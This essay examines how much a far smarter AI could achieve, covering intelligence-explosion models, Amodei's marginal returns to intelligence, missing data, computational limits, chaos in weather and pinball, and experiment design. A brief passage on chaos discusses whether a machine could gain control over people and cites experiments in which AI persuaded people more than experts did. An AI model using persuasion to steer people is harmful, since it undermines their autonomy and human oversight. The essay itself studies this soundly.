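An intelligence explosion in Eth and Davidson's sense need not produce a mind smarter than a person. In the simplest version of their model, every AGI has the same fixed ability. Better software only lets the same chips run more AGIs, so one becomes two, then four, then eight. With *r* at 2, as in the table, chips that initially ran one AGI would run more than a million by day 102. Such a group might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it would surpass people only in degree.

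The full model also allows for cleverer systems, but it measures an improvement in ability only by its effect on research. If a new design made each AGI twice as productive, that would count as one doubling, just like halving the cost of running it. The value of *r* would be the same whether the new AGI worked faster, made fewer mistakes or thought in ways that people cannot follow.

Capability indexes don't settle the question either. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. Twenty doublings would add about 90 points, more than four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows what a system with such a score could do, or whether the relationship would hold that far beyond existing models.

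The loop might also make AI's capabilities even more uneven than they are now, with large gains at some tasks and hardly any at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have wider economic value. An acceleration needs only the narrow kind. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate mathematics and coding problems, keep the ones with answers it can check, and learn from them. Training data is harder to produce this way for tasks such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, where good answers take years to recognise.

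If minds above the human level are possible, a million automated researchers would probably discover how to build one sooner than people would. If Deutsch is right that no such minds are possible, they would produce faster and cheaper minds with larger memories, and their discoveries would remain within human understanding. Chalmers's step to AI++ requires more than speed, because he doesn't count speed as intelligence. To check whether a successor had taken that step, researchers could slow a single copy to human speed, as in the persuasion experiments.

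## How much greater intelligence could achieve

Chess engines beat the best players because chess leaves a lot of room above human skill. Noughts and crosses leaves none, since a careful child can force a draw. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts both games with pinball, where no mind could predict the ball's path for more than a few bounces. A much smarter system would achieve a great deal if most of what people want done resembles chess, and much less if most of it resembles noughts and crosses or pinball.

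### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. He suggests treating intelligence as an input and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The table lists five other things that he thinks can hold up progress.

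| Limiting factor | How it can hold up progress |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and one experiment often has to finish before anyone can plan the next. |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow so fast in some systems that nobody can predict them far ahead. |
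| Constraints from people | Regulation and misplaced fears have reduced the use of nuclear power and supersonic flight. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors. |

Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back at first, and AI to find ways round most of them over time. He rejects both the idea that a very intelligent machine would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. For biology and medicine, he guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years' worth in one, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

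His main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. However, this delay may seem more avoidable in hindsight than it was. Biologists in the 1980s knew many other curious facts about bacteria, and could only have found out which were useful by doing experiments.

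Amodei used the same definition of powerful AI in his 2026 essay. He also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had advanced as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. The speed of that progress doesn't test his forecast of what such AI would do for medicine.

### Waiting for experiments

Suppose people would need five years to design a drug that slows ageing and ten more to test it in a trial. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster could design the drug in about two days, cutting the total from 15 years to just over ten. A machine a million times faster than people would save less than two more days. Amodei accepts that people might double the human lifespan and not know it for years, because no trial would have run long enough.

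One way round this is to find a measurement, perhaps in the blood, that reliably shows how fast someone is ageing. A trial could then finish in months. Researchers could look for one without waiting decades by studying stored blood from people whose later health is on record. They would still need to check that a drug that improves the measurement also lengthens life.

Better drugs also need shorter trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to distinguish the effect from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If one drug needs 10,000 patients, a similar drug with five times the effect needs about 400. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, partly because they worked so well. A smarter designer would still need to run trials, but might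 produce a drug that is much easier to test.

### Missing data

If a man says that the first of his three siblings is male and the second is female, no amount of intelligence can establish the sex of the third. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses this example to challenge Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Three frames could show that the apple is speeding up, but Newton's and Einstein's theories explain this equally well. A machine might list both theories, along with countless others, but it would need more evidence to know which to believe.

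The essay also argues that a mind needs time to work out what its data imply, even when the data contain the answer. People and machines avoid much of this work by reusing what they already know, just as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer needs to add seven eights together. A superintelligence could therefore learn a lot from a little new data, but only after learning a great deal from earlier data.

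This limit applies only when the information is missing. In the CRISPR case, much of it was already in the scientific literature, and a machine that had read everything might have made the connection sooner.

### Problems too large to compute

A delivery firm that wants the shortest round trip through its customers' cities faces the travelling salesman problem. A chip that checked 10¹⁵ routes a second would need about ten years to check every route through 25 cities, and about 140 million years for 30. A machine a million times faster could finish 30 cities in 140 years, but would need almost five billion years for 35. With this method, a vast increase in speed allows only a few more cities.

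Mathematicians can find the shortest route through many cities without checking every route, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* claims that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, but that estimate applies to checking every route. A firm planning a route probably doesn't need the shortest one anyway, since a route 2 per cent longer would cost it little.

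Genewein and colleagues make the same point about complexity theory in general. Its limits usually describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do far better in practice. The limits may also be less certain than they seem. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle can grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. If one is correct, some problems are easier than most experts thought.

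### Physics and logic

Physics sets firmer limits on computing, but current chips are far from some of them. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A current AI chip uses about 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a hundred bits, the chip would use more than two million times the minimum energy.

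The speed of light already limits computing on the scale of the Earth. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the planet, and in that time a chip can do about 130 million steps in a row. A mind spread across the planet would therefore spend a lot of time waiting for messages from its other parts.

No computer can solve certain problems, such as Turing's problem of telling whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a machine could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the machine on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the machine predicts, stopping only if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The machine would be wrong about this program, so no machine can be right about every program, however intelligent it is. But this limit rarely matters in ordinary work. Programmers can easily show that a program that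 counts down from ten will stop, and they can write important software in forms that are easy to check.

Genewein and colleagues list all these limits, and add that rearranging matter takes time and energy. They warn that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. No law of physics or theorem of logic is known to rule out a cure for ageing, but whether one is practical depends on facts about the body not yet discovered.

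### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster with slightly wrong measurements soon has a badly wrong forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days, a figure chosen only for illustration. Cutting the initial error in half then buys two more days before the forecast becomes useless. A thousandfold cut is about ten halvings, so it buys about 20 days. In general,

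extra days = doubling time × log₂(factor by which the initial error falls)

Published doubling times for weather forecasts are similar. A 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, cited in Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), put the doubling time at five days. Joseph Smagorinsky later estimated three days and Edward Lorenz 1.85 days, according to *Horizontal resolution impact short and long range forecast error*. The table shows how many days the formula would add to a forecast.

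| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time in days | Gain from a tenfold cut | Gain from a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney and others, 1966 | 5 | 17 | 50 |
| Smagorinsky, 1969 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Illustration | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Lorenz, 1982 (northern winter) | 1.85 | 6 | 18 |

The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double faster than errors in large weather systems. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran a leading forecast model from starting points that differed by a tenth of today's measurement error. After 15 days, the forecasts differed almost as much as randomly chosen weather for the time of year. One forecast showed slightly mild weather in northern Europe during what was actually a severe cold spell. The researchers concluded that a tenfold cut in initial error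 would add at most five days to today's limit of about ten days.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explains that if smaller errors grow fast enough, forecasts have a limit that no improvement in measurement can overcome. If the first tenfold cut in initial error added five days to a forecast, and each further tenfold cut added half as much as the one before, the total gain would stay below ten days, however precise the instruments became. Published estimates of the limit for weather range from seven to 15 days. According to idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), forecasters would reach it by cutting initial uncertainty by 80 to 90 per cent, which could add four or five days.

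Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to search for small changes to the recorded starting weather that would have produced better forecasts for 2020. Their changes reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and some skill remained after 33 days. But they chose the changes using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. When they used the same starting points in another AI model, the error fell by 21 per cent at most, so many of the changes probably compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to represent the small features where errors grow fastest. The study shows that better starting points exist, at least for this model, but nobody knows whether a smarter forecaster could find them in time.

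### What chaos does and does not rule out

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simpler case, a ball bouncing between three discs. An error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the starting position much more precisely, so a superintelligence couldn't reliably predict the ball's path any further ahead.

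Heninger and Johnson (2023) extend the argument to people in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable even in principle. That would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over someone. But a machine could influence people a lot without such control. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI on average changed people's views more than human experts did, without needing to predict anyone's exact thoughts.

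Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of some chaotic systems are predictable. No one can predict the temperature in Madrid at noon on a particular day in 2040, but July will almost certainly be hotter there than January.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos could also seem to prove that humans can't plan, though they do. It adds that people can sometimes control a system they can't predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. Frequent correction often works too. If an error doubles every two days and an operator returns it to its original size once a day, it never grows by more than about 41 per cent, so the operator needs only a one-day forecast, however long the task lasts.

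A good plan can also avoid the unpredictable parts of a problem. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so they rarely need to predict a long series of bounces. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a superintelligence would make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

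The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts replies that chief executives may also need qualities such as charisma, which would explain the data equally well. The data also cover only humans, so they can't show how well a far more intelligent mind would carry out a long-term plan.

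### Replacing experiments with thought

Choosing better experiments can save far more time than analyzing results faster. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients kills cells, and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take 1,023 weeks, or almost 20 years. A researcher could instead give each ingredient a different ten-digit number made of ones and zeros, then make ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every ingredient with 1 as its first digit, the second contains every ingredient with 1 as its second digit, and so on. The researcher tests all ten mixtures at once and writes 1 for each that kills the cells and 0 for each that doesn't. After a week, the ten results, in order, form the number of the harmful ingredient.

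The method assumes that the tests are reliable and that the ingredients don't affect one another. Nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, so no intelligence could guarantee an answer with nine tests. Someone who tests one ingredient at a time is far from that limit, but a human statistician can reach it.

People may be similarly far from the limits in other fields. One participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Amodei expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks this will matter less than many people imagine because other factors will limit what smarter AI can do. Neither side has evidence from systems far above the human level, since none exist.

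Protein structure prediction is the best-known case of computation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy on most of the proteins in a blind test. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had found the shapes of about 200,000 in half a century.

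This success also shows why worst-case limits can be misleading. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that even a simplified version of the folding problem belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in every case. But AlphaFold only needs to work on proteins like those that evolution has produced, which have patterns it can learn.

AlphaFold still needed data, and it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had found by experiment. Biologists still use experiments to check important details, such as how a protein changes shape when a drug attaches to it. They also can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug is safe. If finding the shape took one year of a twelve-year drug project, predicting it instantly would still leave eleven years of work.

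### What this means for the views on the gap

Where returns to intelligence are low, even a difference in kind may matter little. A mind whose thoughts no person could follow would still only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child, and it would still have to wait ten years for the result of a ten-year trial. A large gap in intelligence therefore doesn't by itself show that the effects would be equally large.

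Where returns are high, a difference in degree can be decisive. Suppose two companies are racing to design a better battery, and the first to patent it will win the whole market. One has an AI that thinks no better than the other's engineers but finishes a month earlier. Those engineers might understand the design perfectly, as Deutsch would expect, and their company might still go out of business.

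The returns to greater intelligence also differ between fields, which matters most to those who deny that there is a single scale of intelligence. A machine that is brilliant at mathematics might do less for medicine than one that is slightly better than people at choosing experiments. If so, the sum of a machine's advantages over people would be a poor predictor of its effects.

How much parity AGI could achieve depends largely on whether progress needs better thinking or just more of it. Amodei's forecast for biology doesn't settle this, because it assumes millions of copies that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He also thinks, though, that major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often with many more talented, creative researchers. If he is right, copies no better than those researchers could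 greatly speed up medicine through numbers and speed alone. But if most projects are already waiting for trial results, most of the copies would have little to do.
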